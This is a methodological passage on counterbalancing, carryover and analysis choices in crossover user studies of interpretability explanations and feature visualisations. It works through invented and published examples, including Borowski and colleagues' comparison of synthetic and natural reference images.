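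Some recent studies of explanations did not use counterbalancing. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people answered questions about models that predict bicycle rentals, first using line plots from the researchers' own type of model, CALM, and then heatmaps from an established type, GA²M. They got 54% right with CALM and 34% with GA²M. The researchers state that they did not counterbalance the order.

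It is unclear which method the order favoured. Practice should have helped the heatmaps, which came second, but participants had also answered five warm-up questions with CALM's plots and none with heatmaps, and they may have been tired by the end. The percentages also come from only two questions per person in each condition, so CALM's lead is 27 correct answers to 17, out of 50 in each condition.

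Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, used the same order for every participant. Staff at a large bank answered six questions about an evaluation of a language model using the raw result files, then six similar questions using a dashboard. The files came first because reviewers at the bank currently receive results that way. Among the ten people who finished, correct answers rose from 27 to 42 out of 60.

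This design is a sensible way to test whether people who already use the files do better after switching to the dashboard. It can't show how much of the gain comes from the dashboard, because everyone had just practised on six questions of the same types. Quériaux and colleagues acknowledge that this practice could favour the dashboard. Practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because correct answers fell from seven to three on one type of question, which asked how many benchmarks the evaluation covered.

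### Why the two blocks need different units

In visualisation studies, another reason to put the condition without the visualisation first is that participants remember what a unit's visualisation showed them. Suppose a visualisation in the first block shows dog snouts, and the same unit returns in the second block without it. The participant will still look for snouts, so accuracy without the visualisation will be too high and the benefit will look too small. Always starting without the visualisation avoids this problem, but in the example above it would inflate the benefit from 10 points to 16. The participant would also have formed some idea of the unit before seeing the visualisation.

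The better solution is to use different units in the two blocks. That creates a new problem, since one set of units may be harder than the other. The researchers therefore have to cross the unit sets with the conditions, so that each set appears with and without visualisations, and in each period. This takes four groups. The table keeps the earlier numbers and makes set 2 harder by 12 points:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | With minus without |
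|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With, set 1: 80 | Without, set 2: 64 | 16 |
| 2 | Without, set 1: 70 | With, set 2: 74 | 4 |
| 3 | With, set 2: 68 | Without, set 1: 76 | −8 |
| 4 | Without, set 2: 58 | With, set 1: 86 | 28 |

No group gives the right answer by itself, but the four differences average 10. With only two groups, the answer depends on which two the researchers run:

| Groups used | What always occurs together | Apparent benefit |
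|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Visualisation and the easier set | 22 |
| 2 and 3 | Visualisation and the harder set | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | Visualisation and the first period | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | Visualisation and the second period | 16 |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | Unit set and period | 10 |

Two factors that always occur together are confounded, so the data can't show which of them caused a difference. The easiest mistake is to use only groups 1 and 4, which look like a proper AB/BA design because half the participants start with the visualisation and half start without it. Groups 2 and 3 look just as proper, but using only those would lead the researchers to conclude that a helpful visualisation is slightly harmful.

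Groups 1 and 2 are enough to recover the correct benefit, so a small study can use only these two. However, the researchers then can't separate the effect of practice from the difficulty of the units. Average accuracy in these groups falls from 75 in the first period to 69 in the second, which looks like fatigue, but the participants improved and the units in the second period were harder. If the visualisation helped more in the second period, the researchers also couldn't tell whether the reason was practice or those particular units.

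Johnson and colleagues used all four groups for their 24 participants, with two sets of five security warnings in place of units. They tried to match the sets in advance by type of weakness, intended share of false alarms, and length and complexity of the code. Participants still judged only 41% of the warnings correctly in one set and 64% in the other. The difference between the two versions of the tool was much smaller, with 53% correct for the new version and 46% for the other. If each version had been tested with only one set, the new version's 7-point lead could have been roughly 30 points, or a deficit of about 16. Matching sets in advance is worth doing, but it doesn't replace crossing them with the versions.

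A mistake also left their design slightly unbalanced. The recordings showed that one participant had used the tools in the opposite order to the one on the form. After the researchers corrected this, the groups had six, seven, five and six people, and each tool went with one set 13 times and with the other 11 times. Since the sets were 23 points apart, this could shift a simple comparison of the tools by about 2 points.

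In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) faced the problem that participants can't unsee a description of a language model unit once they have read it. They asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that should activate a unit, based on either an ordinary description or one in a structured notation. Each expert saw the two kinds of description for different units. Half of the experts started with the ordinary descriptions, and half worked on one collection of units and the rest on another. The published protocol doesn't specify whether the researchers crossed these two splits.

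Each expert worked with both kinds of description, but on different units, so the comparison for any single unit is between different people. With 24 experts each seeing six descriptions, spread over 12 units, about six people saw each version of a unit. Participants did as well or better with the structured notation on 9 of the 12 units, but the result for each unit is weak evidence on its own.

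### More than two conditions

A study might compare feature visualisations, natural reference images and no references. These three conditions have six possible orders, while four conditions have 24 and five have 120. Using every order, known as full permutation, balances the conditions completely, but it needs at least one participant per order and soon becomes impractical as conditions are added.

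A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are conditions. Each condition appears once in every row and once in every position. Here are two for four conditions:

| Group | Simple square | Balanced square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

In the simple square, B comes immediately after A in three of the four groups and first in the other. If A is a set of sharp photographs and B is a set of visualisations, those three groups see the visualisations in an unflattering contrast. In the balanced square, often called a Williams square, each condition comes immediately after every other condition exactly once. With three or five conditions, this balance takes twice as many orders as conditions, so three conditions require all six possible orders.

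The unit sets have to rotate too. With three conditions (A, B and C) and three sets (1, 2 and 3), the sequences A1 B2 C3, B3 C1 A2 and C2 A3 B1 pair each condition with each set once and place each condition in each period once. This takes three groups, fewer than the two-condition study, because no such arrangement exists for two conditions and two sets. The three sequences don't balance which condition follows which, since B never comes just before A. Adding the same three sequences in reverse order fixes this but requires three more groups.

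### Deciding who goes into which group

The simplest method is to alternate, giving odd-numbered participants AB and even-numbered participants BA. This keeps the groups nearly equal in size as people enrol, but whoever runs the sessions knows which sequence comes next and could, without quite meaning to, schedule a keen volunteer for the sequence that favours the result they hope for.

Quériaux and colleagues avoided that risk by having a server alternate the arrangement of their two question sets from one participant to the next, but dropout left the arrangements unbalanced. Of the 14 people who reached the first question, ten finished, and eight of those ten had the same arrangement. The comparison of the files with the dashboard therefore included 60% of any difference in difficulty between the sets. To produce the whole gain of 25 percentage points, one set would have had to be about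 42 points easier. That seems unlikely for sets with matching question types, but a smaller distortion is quite possible. Giving new participants the places that dropouts had left would have helped.

Tossing a coin for each participant, or simple randomisation, makes the next assignment impossible to predict. In a small study, it also tends to produce uneven groups. The table shows the chances for ten people, and what happens in the AB/BA example if the researchers simply average everyone's scores in each condition:

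| Split | Chance | Apparent benefit (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 24.6% | 10 |
| 6 and 4 | 41.0% | 8.8 or 11.2 |
| 7 and 3 | 23.4% | 7.6 or 12.4 |
| 8 and 2 | 8.8% | 6.4 or 13.6 |
| 9 and 1, or 10 and 0 | 2.1% | 5.2 or less, or 14.8 or more |

About one study in three would have a split of 7 and 3 or worse. If each group has at least one participant, the researchers can remove the bias by calculating the difference within each group and averaging the two. But with a split of 8 and 2, two people determine half of the result, and the standard error is 25% larger than with equal groups.

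Blocked randomisation avoids uneven groups by shuffling assignments within small batches. (Statisticians call these batches blocks, but they are unrelated to the two blocks of a session.) A batch of four might contain two ABs and two BAs in random order, so ten people in batches of four, four and two always split evenly. For the four-group design, each batch contains every group once. Ten people would then form two groups of three and two groups of two, so it is better to recruit eight or twelve. The person running the sessions shouldn't know the batch size, because they could use it to work out the last assignment in each batch from the earlier ones.

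Groups of equal size can still differ in traits such as experience. If four of the ten participants have worked on interpretability before, a random split into two groups of five puts at least three of them in the same group 52% of the time. Stratification reduces this risk by first sorting people into experts and novices, then randomising in batches within each category. With ten people, one such trait is about the limit, because each additional trait makes the categories smaller.

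Johnson and colleagues stratified their assignment, but not by security expertise. They argue that this doesn't bias the comparison of the tools, because each participant serves as their own control. That is right if skill adds the same amount to both of a person's scores, but experts may also gain less from practice. Suppose that experts improve by 2 points between periods and novices by 10, and that all the experts are in the AB group and all the novices in the BA group. If tool A is truly better by 10 points, the measured difference is 8 for the experts and 20 for the novices. The average of the two groups is 14 instead of 10, because the practice effects no longer cancel.

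Uneven expertise can also make a difference between the groups hard to explain. In a preliminary study, Johnson and colleagues had 20 people judge security warnings with an early prototype and with Qodana, an existing tool. The ten who started with the prototype classified 52% correctly with it and then 56% with Qodana. The other ten classified 24% correctly with Qodana and then 30% with the prototype. Both groups improved slightly in the second period, and the tools were only 1 point apart when averaged over the two groups. But the group that started with the prototype scored 27 points higher overall. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the order of the tools, and starting with the prototype may have taught people something that lasted. However, the results would look much the same if the stronger participants had happened to be in that group.

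## Separating the effect of the visualisation from order and carryover

Averaging the two groups' results in an AB/BA study cancels the effect of practice, but it doesn't cancel carryover if one condition affects the next block more than the other does. Suppose feature visualisations teach people to look for textures instead of whole objects. Participants who start with the visualisations may keep looking for textures in the second block, and do better without the visualisations than they otherwise would have.

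### The four expected averages

The standard model treats each score as a sum: overall mean + person + period + condition + carryover + error. In symbols, following Koner (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*,

$$y = \mu + s + \pi_j + \tau_c + \lambda_{c'} + e$$

where $s$ is how far this person usually scores above or below the mean, $\pi_j$ is the effect of period $j$, $\tau_c$ is the effect of the current condition and $e$ is random variation. The carryover term $\lambda_{c'}$ comes from the condition in the previous period, so it is zero in the first. A is again the condition with the visualisation. Over many people, $s$ and $e$ average out to zero, which leaves four expected averages:

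| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AB | $\mu + \pi_1 + \tau_A$ | $\mu + \pi_2 + \tau_B + \lambda_A$ |
| BA | $\mu + \pi_1 + \tau_B$ | $\mu + \pi_2 + \tau_A + \lambda_B$ |

The researchers want to know $\tau = \tau_A - \tau_B$, the true effect of the visualisation. To estimate it, they subtract each group's second average from its first. The AB group gives $(\pi_1 - \pi_2) + \tau - \lambda_A$, and the BA group gives $(\pi_1 - \pi_2) - \tau - \lambda_B$. Half the difference between these two results is

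$$\tau - \frac{\lambda_A - \lambda_B}{2}$$

The period effects cancel, and the result is the same number that researchers get by averaging the two groups' A-minus-B differences. On average, it equals the true effect minus half the difference in carryover, so carryover doesn't bias the result if it is equal for both conditions.

If the visualisations teach something that lasts, $\lambda_A$ is larger than $\lambda_B$ and the estimate is too low. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) is about this kind of *behavioral carryover*, where a treatment changes what people do afterwards. When the carryover is positive, a one-sided test for a benefit produces no extra false positives but misses more real effects. Negative carryover is more dangerous because it makes the estimate too high and produces extra false positives. It could come from a contrast effect,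 where people rate their understanding lower without visualisations because they have just had them. In that case $\lambda_A$ is negative and the visualisations look more useful than they are.

### Four answers from one study

Here is an invented example. Participants rate from 1 to 5 how well they understand a set of units, once with visualisations (A) and once without (B), and the groups average:

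| Sequence | Block 1 | Block 2 | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| BA | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

The effect of the visualisations could be any of four numbers, depending on which averages the researchers use:

| Data used | Effect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups, both blocks | 0.75 | A and B carry over equally |
| AB group only | 0.4 | Ratings would not have changed between blocks if the condition had stayed the same, and A leaves nothing behind |
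| BA group only | 1.1 | The same, with B leaving nothing behind |
| First block only | 0.9 | The two groups would have given the same ratings under the same condition |

Testing a single group in one fixed order is the worst choice, because practice alone makes the estimate wrong unless carryover happens to cancel it, which researchers shouldn't count on. Comparing two groups on their first block requires no assumption about practice or carryover, because no block came before it, but it does assume that the groups rate equally generously. Random assignment makes this true on average, though in any particular study one group may include more generous raters. Combining both blocks makes the estimate much less sensitive to differences in generosity, but it assumes that carryover is equal in the two orders.

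Estimating the carryover from the data and correcting for it gives the same answer as using the first block alone. Under the model, the difference in carryover equals the difference between the groups' totals. The AB group's two averages add up to 7.4 and the BA group's to 7.1, so the difference in carryover would be 0.3. Adding half of that, 0.15, to the uncorrected estimate of 0.75 gives 0.9, which is the first-block estimate.

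### Three explanations that fit equally well

Carryover isn't the only possible reason for the difference of 0.3. Each of these explanations reproduces all four averages exactly, starting from 3.0 for the BA group in the first block:

| Explanation | Effect of the visualisations | Rise in the second block | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carryover | 0.9 | 0.2 | Having seen visualisations earlier adds 0.3 |
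| Condition-by-period interaction | 0.9 in block 1, 0.6 in block 2 | 0.5 without visualisations | Nothing |
| Different groups | 0.75 | 0.35 | People in the AB group rate everything 0.15 higher |

In the second explanation, the visualisations help less once people are used to the task, perhaps because practised participants can manage without them. Statisticians call this a condition-by-period interaction, and it involves no carryover from the first condition. In the third, the visualisations help equally in both blocks, but the AB group happens to contain people who rate more generously.

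The data can't distinguish between carryover, an interaction and a difference between the groups because four averages contain only three independent differences. One is needed to estimate the effect of the condition and another to estimate the effect of the period, which leaves only one for the other three effects. More participants would make the averages more precise and a chance difference between randomly assigned groups less likely, but would not separate carryover from an interaction. The gap between the two groups in Johnson and colleagues' preliminary study was ambiguous for the same reason.

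### Why testing for carryover makes matters worse

A researcher might still test whether the groups' totals differ by more than chance would explain. This test is weak because it compares different people. Suppose the invented study has $n = 20$ people in each group. People's usual ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma_s = 0.6$, and each person's average for a block varies around their usual rating with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$. Koner's formulas then give:

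| Estimate | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Combined effect | $\sigma^2/n$ | 0.11 |
| First-block effect | $2(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma^2)/n$ | 0.25 |
| Difference in carryover | $4(2\sigma_s^2 + \sigma^2)/n$ | 0.44 |

The estimated difference in carryover is 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 1.2. The combined effect of 0.75 could therefore be too low by almost 0.6 or too high by almost 0.3 without the difference in carryover being statistically significant. The researchers would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a carryover difference of 0.3, even with a lenient 10% significance threshold. They would need about 17 in each group to detect a visualisation effect of 0.3.

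For many years, researchers used this test anyway, as the first step of a two-stage procedure that Grizzle proposed in 1965. They analysed both blocks unless the test for carryover was significant, in which case they kept only the first. Grizzle recommended the 10% threshold because he knew that the test was weak.

The procedure tends to discard the second block when the first-block comparison is most likely to be misleading. Suppose there is no carryover, but the AB group happens to include several generous raters. They raise the group's total, so the test may indicate carryover. The researchers then compare only the first-block ratings, where the same raters make the visualisations look better. Using both blocks would have cancelled out their generosity.

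With the standard deviations above, the carryover estimate and the first-block estimate correlate at 0.89. If the visualisations had no effect and there was no carryover, about 40% of the studies that switched to the first-block estimate would show a significant effect there, instead of the intended 5%. Since only one study in ten would switch, the procedure's overall false-positive rate would be about 8.5%. Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the procedure produces too many false positives even without carryover, and that carryover makes this worse.

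The two-stage procedure is unreliable even with a better test for carryover. Kabaila and Vicendese (2011), in *The Performance of a Two-Stage Analysis of ABAB/BABA Crossover Trials*, examined a design with four periods, in which researchers can estimate carryover by comparing each person with themselves. They tested for carryover at the 10% threshold and then calculated a 95% confidence interval by whichever method the test selected. At the worst-case amount of carryover, this interval contained the true effect only 47% of the time. Larger samples don't help, because the test then catches that amount of carryover but a smaller amount that escapes detection becomes just as harmful.

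The two-stage procedure has remained in use. In *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance*, Romano, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) had 42 students fix bugs in two programs, once in a quiet room and once with loud recorded speech. The carryover test gave $p = 0.036$, so they discarded the second block. In the first block, students in the quiet room averaged 0.48 on a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many bugs they fixed with how many of their fixes were right. Those in the noisy room averaged 0.31, a significant difference ($p = 0.024$).

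This result may well be right, but the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Koner describes a correction, proposed by the statistician Stephen Senn, that multiplies the threshold for the first-block test by the threshold for the carryover test. Romano and colleagues used 5% for both, so their first-block result would have to reach $p = 0.0025$. This correction is usually too strict, so failing it doesn't show that noise is harmless, but it does show how much the strength of the evidence depends on how the researchers came to rely on the first block.

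Some researchers test for carryover but don't use the result to choose their analysis. The protocol for a drug trial, *Compensatory changes in energy balance during dapagliflozin treatment in type 2 diabetes*, includes a test for a treatment-by-period interaction at the 10% level. If the interaction is significant, the researchers will interpret the results cautiously, but they will not switch to analysing only the first period. They cite Senn's advice and the extra false positives that switching would cause.

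### Why a rest break doesn't remove learning

In drug trials, researchers often deal with carryover by adding a washout, a gap between the periods that is long enough for the first drug to leave the body. A short break wouldn't do the same in a visualisation study, because participants who have learned to read feature visualisations would still have the skill afterwards. The break would have to be long enough for them to forget it, and nobody knows how long that is.

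Romano and colleagues gave their students a 30-minute washout break and still found a significant difference between the groups' totals. The groups may have differed by chance, so this doesn't prove that the break failed. But the researchers acknowledge that a washout can be too short and that the necessary length is usually unknown in advance.

A break is still useful because it reduces fatigue. Using different units in the two blocks also helps. Neither measure removes a general strategy that people can apply to any unit, such as checking the texture before the shape.

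### Choosing an analysis or a design in advance

The two-stage procedure goes wrong because the choice of analysis depends on the data. Researchers who expect strong carryover can instead decide before the study to use only the first block. The resulting estimate is free of carryover, but in the invented example its standard error is more than twice that of the combined estimate. Matching the combined estimate's precision would take almost five times as many people. If only the first block will be analysed, it makes more sense to run a between-subject study in which each participant completes one block.

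Researchers who expect mild carryover are usually better off with both blocks. Koner gives a condition for when the combined estimate is more likely than the first-block estimate to detect a real effect:

$$\left|\frac{\lambda_A - \lambda_B}{\tau}\right| < 2 - \sqrt{2(1 - \rho)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two scores. In the example it is 0.59, and the right-hand side is 1.09. The crossover is therefore more likely to detect an effect unless the difference in carryover is larger than the effect of the visualisations. However, if the carryover difference is half as large as the true effect, the crossover will probably find that the visualisations help but will understate the benefit by a quarter.

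Another option is to add two groups that don't switch, AA and BB. These groups can separate the three explanations for the invented data, because each predicts a different change between the blocks:

| Explanation | Rise in the AA group | Rise in the BB group |
|---|---|---|
| Carryover | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Condition-by-period interaction | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Different groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Each rise is measured within the same people, so generous raters no longer affect it much. The first row relies on the assumption that the effect of visualisations carries over equally whether or not the next block also has them. Kabaila and Vicendese cite several statisticians who call this assumption unrealistic, and it seems doubtful here too. Someone who has learned from one set of visualisations to look for textures may gain little more from that lesson when viewing another set.

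Adding periods also makes it possible to estimate carryover within people, but simply repeating the two conditions isn't an easy solution. In the ABAB/BABA design that Kabaila and Vicendese studied, the usual estimate is off by three quarters of the difference in carryover, compared with half in an AB/BA design. This is because three of the four periods now follow another condition. Researchers can remove the bias with a different combination of the four averages:

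$$D_1 - \tfrac{1}{4}D_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}D_3 - \tfrac{1}{4}D_4$$

where $D_j$ is the ABAB group's average in period $j$ minus the BABA group's. The price is a variance 5.5 times that of the usual estimate. For the same number of measurements, a between-subject study would be more precise unless $\sigma_s^2$ is at least 4.5 times $\sigma^2$. In the invented example it is only 1.4 times as large.

Koner also describes designs that mix switching and repetition, such as one using the sequences ABA, BAB, AAB and BBA. These designs can separate carryover from other effects more efficiently, but each additional period gives participants another chance to tire or drop out. In a study of feature visualisations, each period also needs its own set of units.

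### Mixed models

The calculations so far use one average per person and block. A real study has many answers per person, on many units, and researchers can analyse them all together with a mixed model. For participant $i$ and unit $k$, a suitable one is

$$y_{ik} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_{ik} + \beta_2 P_{ik} + \beta_3 G_i + (u_i + v_i C_{ik}) + (w_k + z_k C_{ik}) + e_{ik}$$

The first four terms are fixed effects, and the researchers estimate a single number for each. $C$ is 1 with the visualisation and 0 without it, $P$ is 1 in the second block and 0 in the first, and $G$ is 1 for the BA group and 0 for the AB group. The effect of the visualisation is $\beta_1$.

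The terms in brackets are random effects. The model treats the participants and units as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Participants differ in how high they score in general ($u_i$) and how much they benefit from visualisations ($v_i$). Units differ in how easy they are to understand ($w_k$) and how helpful their visualisations are ($z_k$). For right-or-wrong answers, researchers use a version that predicts the log odds of a correct answer.

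Without these terms, 24 people giving 25 answers each would count as 600 independent observations, and the confidence interval would be far too narrow. Leaving out only $v_i$ or $z_k$ can have a similar effect, because the model then has the same visualisation effect for every person, or for every unit. The discussion of small panels covers how much people and units vary.

A mixed model doesn't solve the carryover problem. Fitted to the invented averages, it gives $\beta_1 = 0.75$, $\beta_2 = 0.35$ and $\beta_3 = -0.15$. The last number could be either a harmless difference between the groups or carryover, and if it is carryover, 0.75 is too low. The sequence term shows that the groups differ, but it doesn't correct the estimated effect of the visualisation.

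There doesn't seem to be a survey of how researchers analyse crossover studies of feature visualisations, but there is one for software engineering, where the experiments are similarly small and also involve learning. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, reviewed 67 experiments with a median of 21 participants. They examined four threats to validity: practice or fatigue, the order of the conditions, differences between people, and carryover. They report that researchers addressed 29.5% of the threats properly, although by their own breakdown the analyses explicitly modelled only 23.8%. Researchers ignored 47% of the threats, and none of the 67 analyses modelled all four.

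All of these experiments came from papers that cited guidelines for analysing crossovers, which Vegas, one of the reviewers, had co-written. Frattini and colleagues therefore think that analyses in the rest of the field are probably worse. They found that 29 of the experiments used simple significance tests, and that some researchers seemed to think counterbalancing had already dealt with the threats. But a practice effect that the analysis ignores adds to the random variation and can hide a real benefit.

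Only two experiments (3%) modelled carryover. The omission is partly excusable because an AB/BA analysis can't separate carryover from an interaction, and the guidelines accept an open acknowledgement in such cases. Seventeen experiments included such an acknowledgement. Six tested for carryover in isolation, which the reviewers discourage.

### A crossover of written explanations

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) illustrates these analyses with real data. In the study, 128 people looked at seven charts and heatmaps that explain predictive models. One highlighted the words in a biography that had led a model to predict the person's job. Participants saw the same charts in two blocks, once alone and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model. Half of the participants started with the block that included the written explanations.

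Both conditions included the charts, so the study measured the benefit of the text. It did not test feature visualisations, because none of the charts showed what a unit responds to. The outcome was also subjective, since participants rated statements such as "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The design and analysis are still the same as for a visualisation study with ratings.

Over both blocks, the written explanations raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points. The benefit was 0.455 for people who started without the text and 0.247 for people who started with it. The first block alone gave 0.349, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.59. The remaining averages follow from the published figures:

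| Order | Block 1 | Block 2 | With minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without text first | 3.56 | 4.02 | 0.455 |
| With text first | 3.91 | 3.66 | 0.247 |

If everyone gives ratings 0.10 higher in the second block, a benefit of 0.35 from the text looks like 0.45 when the text comes second and 0.25 when it comes first, which almost exactly matches the results. This is a simpler explanation than Truss and colleagues' suggestion that people who had first struggled with the charts alone gained more from the text. The difference between the two orders therefore isn't evidence that either group learned more from the text.

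Unequal carryover would instead make the benefit differ between the blocks, but the benefit was 0.35 in both. This is a little surprising, because everyone saw the same seven charts twice and those who had read the text first could have remembered it. The equal benefits support the combined estimate, but even 128 people give only an imprecise estimate of the carryover difference. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a margin of about ±0.4, so the combined estimate could still be off by 0.2.

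The results for trust are less consistent between blocks. The combined benefit was 0.26, but the first block alone gave only 0.095, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.32, so the second block must have given about 0.42. Perhaps the bare charts seemed less trustworthy to people who had just read fluent explanations of them, or the groups differed by chance.

By another rough calculation, a carryover test for trust would have given a p-value of about 0.09, just below Grizzle's threshold. Under the two-stage procedure, the researchers would have discarded half their data and reported no significant effect on trust. Truss and colleagues instead preregistered both analyses, with the combined one as primary, and they report both. They point out that the first-block interval includes the combined estimate of 0.26. They also note that the evidence for an effect on trust comes from comparing people with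 themselves, and that the comparison between people doesn't independently confirm it.

Their mixed model also shows why the choice of random effects matters. The registered version assumed that the text helped everyone equally, and the standard error of the effect on understanding was 0.041. When the researchers allowed the benefit to vary between people, the effect stayed at 0.35 but the standard error rose to 0.066. The benefit varied a great deal (standard deviation 0.49), and about a quarter of the participants rated their understanding lower with the text than without it. The second model still treats the seven charts as fixed, so its confidence interval applies to new people looking at these charts but not to new charts. This would be a serious limitation in a study of feature visualisations, because researchers who test a dozen units usually want to draw conclusions about thousands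 of untested ones.

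## Synthetic against natural images: a counterbalanced study in full

Borowski and colleagues believed they were the first to test how well people can predict the activations of units in the middle of an image network. They released their study in October 2020 and presented it in May 2021 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested the 2017 visualisation method of Olah and colleagues and included natural reference images only as a simple baseline, so they were surprised when participants predicted activations better with the natural images.

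The network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. The network and the visualisation method are now old, so the exact accuracies are mostly of historical interest. The design is still worth studying closely because it handles several difficult problems well and its gaps are easy to overlook.

### Ten experts and 45 units

InceptionV1 has nine modules, each with four parallel branches. For the first experiment, the researchers picked one unit at random from every branch of every module, 36 in total, and added nine units that looked especially clear. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged each unit three times, once with synthetic references, once with natural references and once with no references. Each set of references contained nine strong and nine weak images. The participants sat in a darkened room with their chins on a rest, had no time limit, and learned the right answer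 after every trial.

Each session began and ended with trials without references. In between, blocks with synthetic references alternated with blocks with natural ones, and the order switched from one participant to the next. Participants answered 18 catch trials (easy questions that check attention), three per block, which implies six of these blocks, presumably with 15 ordinary trials each.

Alternating in short blocks limits the effect of practice even before counterbalancing. If the first block is synthetic, the natural blocks come one place later on average. If practice raises accuracy by 1 point per block, natural images get a 1-point advantage. The advantage would be 3 points if all three synthetic blocks came first. Reversing the order for half of the participants cancels the advantage in both cases.

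The disadvantage is that carryover can bias the estimate more. Five of the six blocks follow a block of the other type, so under the standard crossover model the estimate is off by five sixths of any difference in carryover, compared with half in a plain AB/BA design.

The researchers also rotated the query images, which they prepared as numbered sets of photographs for every unit. Participant 4, for example, judged set 4 without references, set 5 with natural references and set 6 with synthetic ones. Participant 3 judged set 5 with synthetic references. Nine of the ten sets that appeared with natural references therefore also appeared with synthetic ones, so an unusually easy set couldn't favour one condition much.

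People chose correctly 92 ± 2% of the time with natural references and 82 ± 4% with synthetic ones (margins are two standard errors). That is fewer than four mistakes in 45 trials with natural references and about eight with synthetic ones. Without references, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references and chose the highest confidence level much more often.

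The accuracy result is convincing for a study of ten people, because the gap is large and each person serves as their own control. The evidence on confidence is weaker than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because the test treated every answer as independent. None of the tests the researchers describe accounts for block order, so any practice effect was counted as random variation, though this matters less because the accuracy gap is large.

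### Four presentation schemes and their order

Published feature visualisations sometimes show one image per unit and sometimes several, with or without weakly activating images for contrast. The second experiment tested whether this choice makes a difference. Its 23 participants, ten experts and 13 lay people, saw reference images in four schemes: one strongly activating image ("1"), one strong and one weak ("1+1"), nine strong ("9"), and nine strong and nine weak ("9+9").

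Borowski and colleagues drew 80 new and old units from every second module and divided them into four sets of 20, A to D. Each participant worked through all four schemes, with a different set for each, and judged every unit once with natural references and once with synthetic ones. Four schemes have 24 possible orders, of which the researchers used four:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
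|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (A) | 1+1 (B) | 9 (C) | 9+9 (D) |
| 2 | 1 (B) | 9 (D) | 1+1 (C) | 9+9 (A) |
| 3 | 9+9 (B) | 1+1 (D) | 9 (A) | 1 (C) |
| 4 | 9+9 (C) | 9 (B) | 1+1 (A) | 1 (D) |

(The published table numbers the schemes from 0 to 3. The labels above assume that the numbers follow the order in which the researchers list the schemes.)

Every scheme meets every unit set exactly once, so a difficult set lowers all four schemes equally. The positions are less well balanced. The schemes with the least and the most information, 1 and 9+9, are always first or last, while 1+1 and 9 are always second or third. Since the average position is 2.5 for every scheme, a steady drift cancels, but other kinds of drift need not:

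| Points added in positions 1 to 4 | Average gain for 1 and 9+9 | Average gain for 1+1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady learning: 0, 2, 4, 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast learning that levels off: 0, 6, 8, 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Learning, then fatigue: 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0 | 4 |

This harms some comparisons more than others. Comparing natural with synthetic images within a scheme is fairly safe, because both types appear in the same position. So is comparing 1 with 9+9, since each comes first in two orders and last in the other two. The average benefits of more images and of weak ones are also safe, because each is estimated by comparing two pairs of schemes, and each pair has one scheme that comes first or last and one in the middle.

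The exception is the question of whether weak images help more when there are nine of them. If participants learn quickly and then level off, the estimated benefit of adding one weak image to one strong image is 3 points too high, and the estimated benefit of adding nine weak images to nine strong ones is 3 points too low, so the difference between the two estimates is off by 6 points.

The researchers could have avoided this problem without using more orders. In the following arrangement, every scheme occupies every position once and still meets every unit set once:

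| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (A) | 1+1 (B) | 9 (C) | 9+9 (D) |
| 2 | 1+1 (C) | 1 (D) | 9+9 (A) | 9 (B) |
| 3 | 9 (D) | 9+9 (C) | 1 (B) | 1+1 (A) |
| 4 | 9+9 (B) | 9 (A) | 1+1 (D) | 1 (C) |

The 23 participants also didn't fill the original table. A full cycle takes eight people, because each of the four orders has to occur once with natural references first and once with synthetic references first. Participants 1 to 4 started with natural references, participants 5 to 8 with synthetic ones, and so on in groups of four. Experts and lay people saw the same images, which suggests that both groups started at the top of the list. If so, the four orders had seven, six, five and five participants, and 14 people started with natural references and nine with synthetic ones.

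This imbalance is too small to explain the results. If practice added 6 points to whichever type came second, the measured lead of natural images would be 1.3 points too small. Eight experts and 16 lay people, one more person in total than the study had, would have filled the table exactly.

Unlike in the first experiment, the query images did not rotate between the two reference types. Natural references always came with odd-numbered sets of query images, and synthetic references with even-numbered sets. One type could therefore have been paired with slightly easier photographs by chance, though such differences should mostly average out over 80 units.

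### One photograph against 18 visualisations

Natural images gave higher accuracy than synthetic ones in all four schemes. The table shows the schemes with the least and the most information, along with the first experiment:

| | Synthetic | Natural | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, 1 | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| Second experiment, 9+9 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | 19 points | 3.9 |
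| First experiment, 9+9 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | 10 points | 2.5 |

(The abstract gives 65% for a single synthetic image, while the results section gives 64%.)

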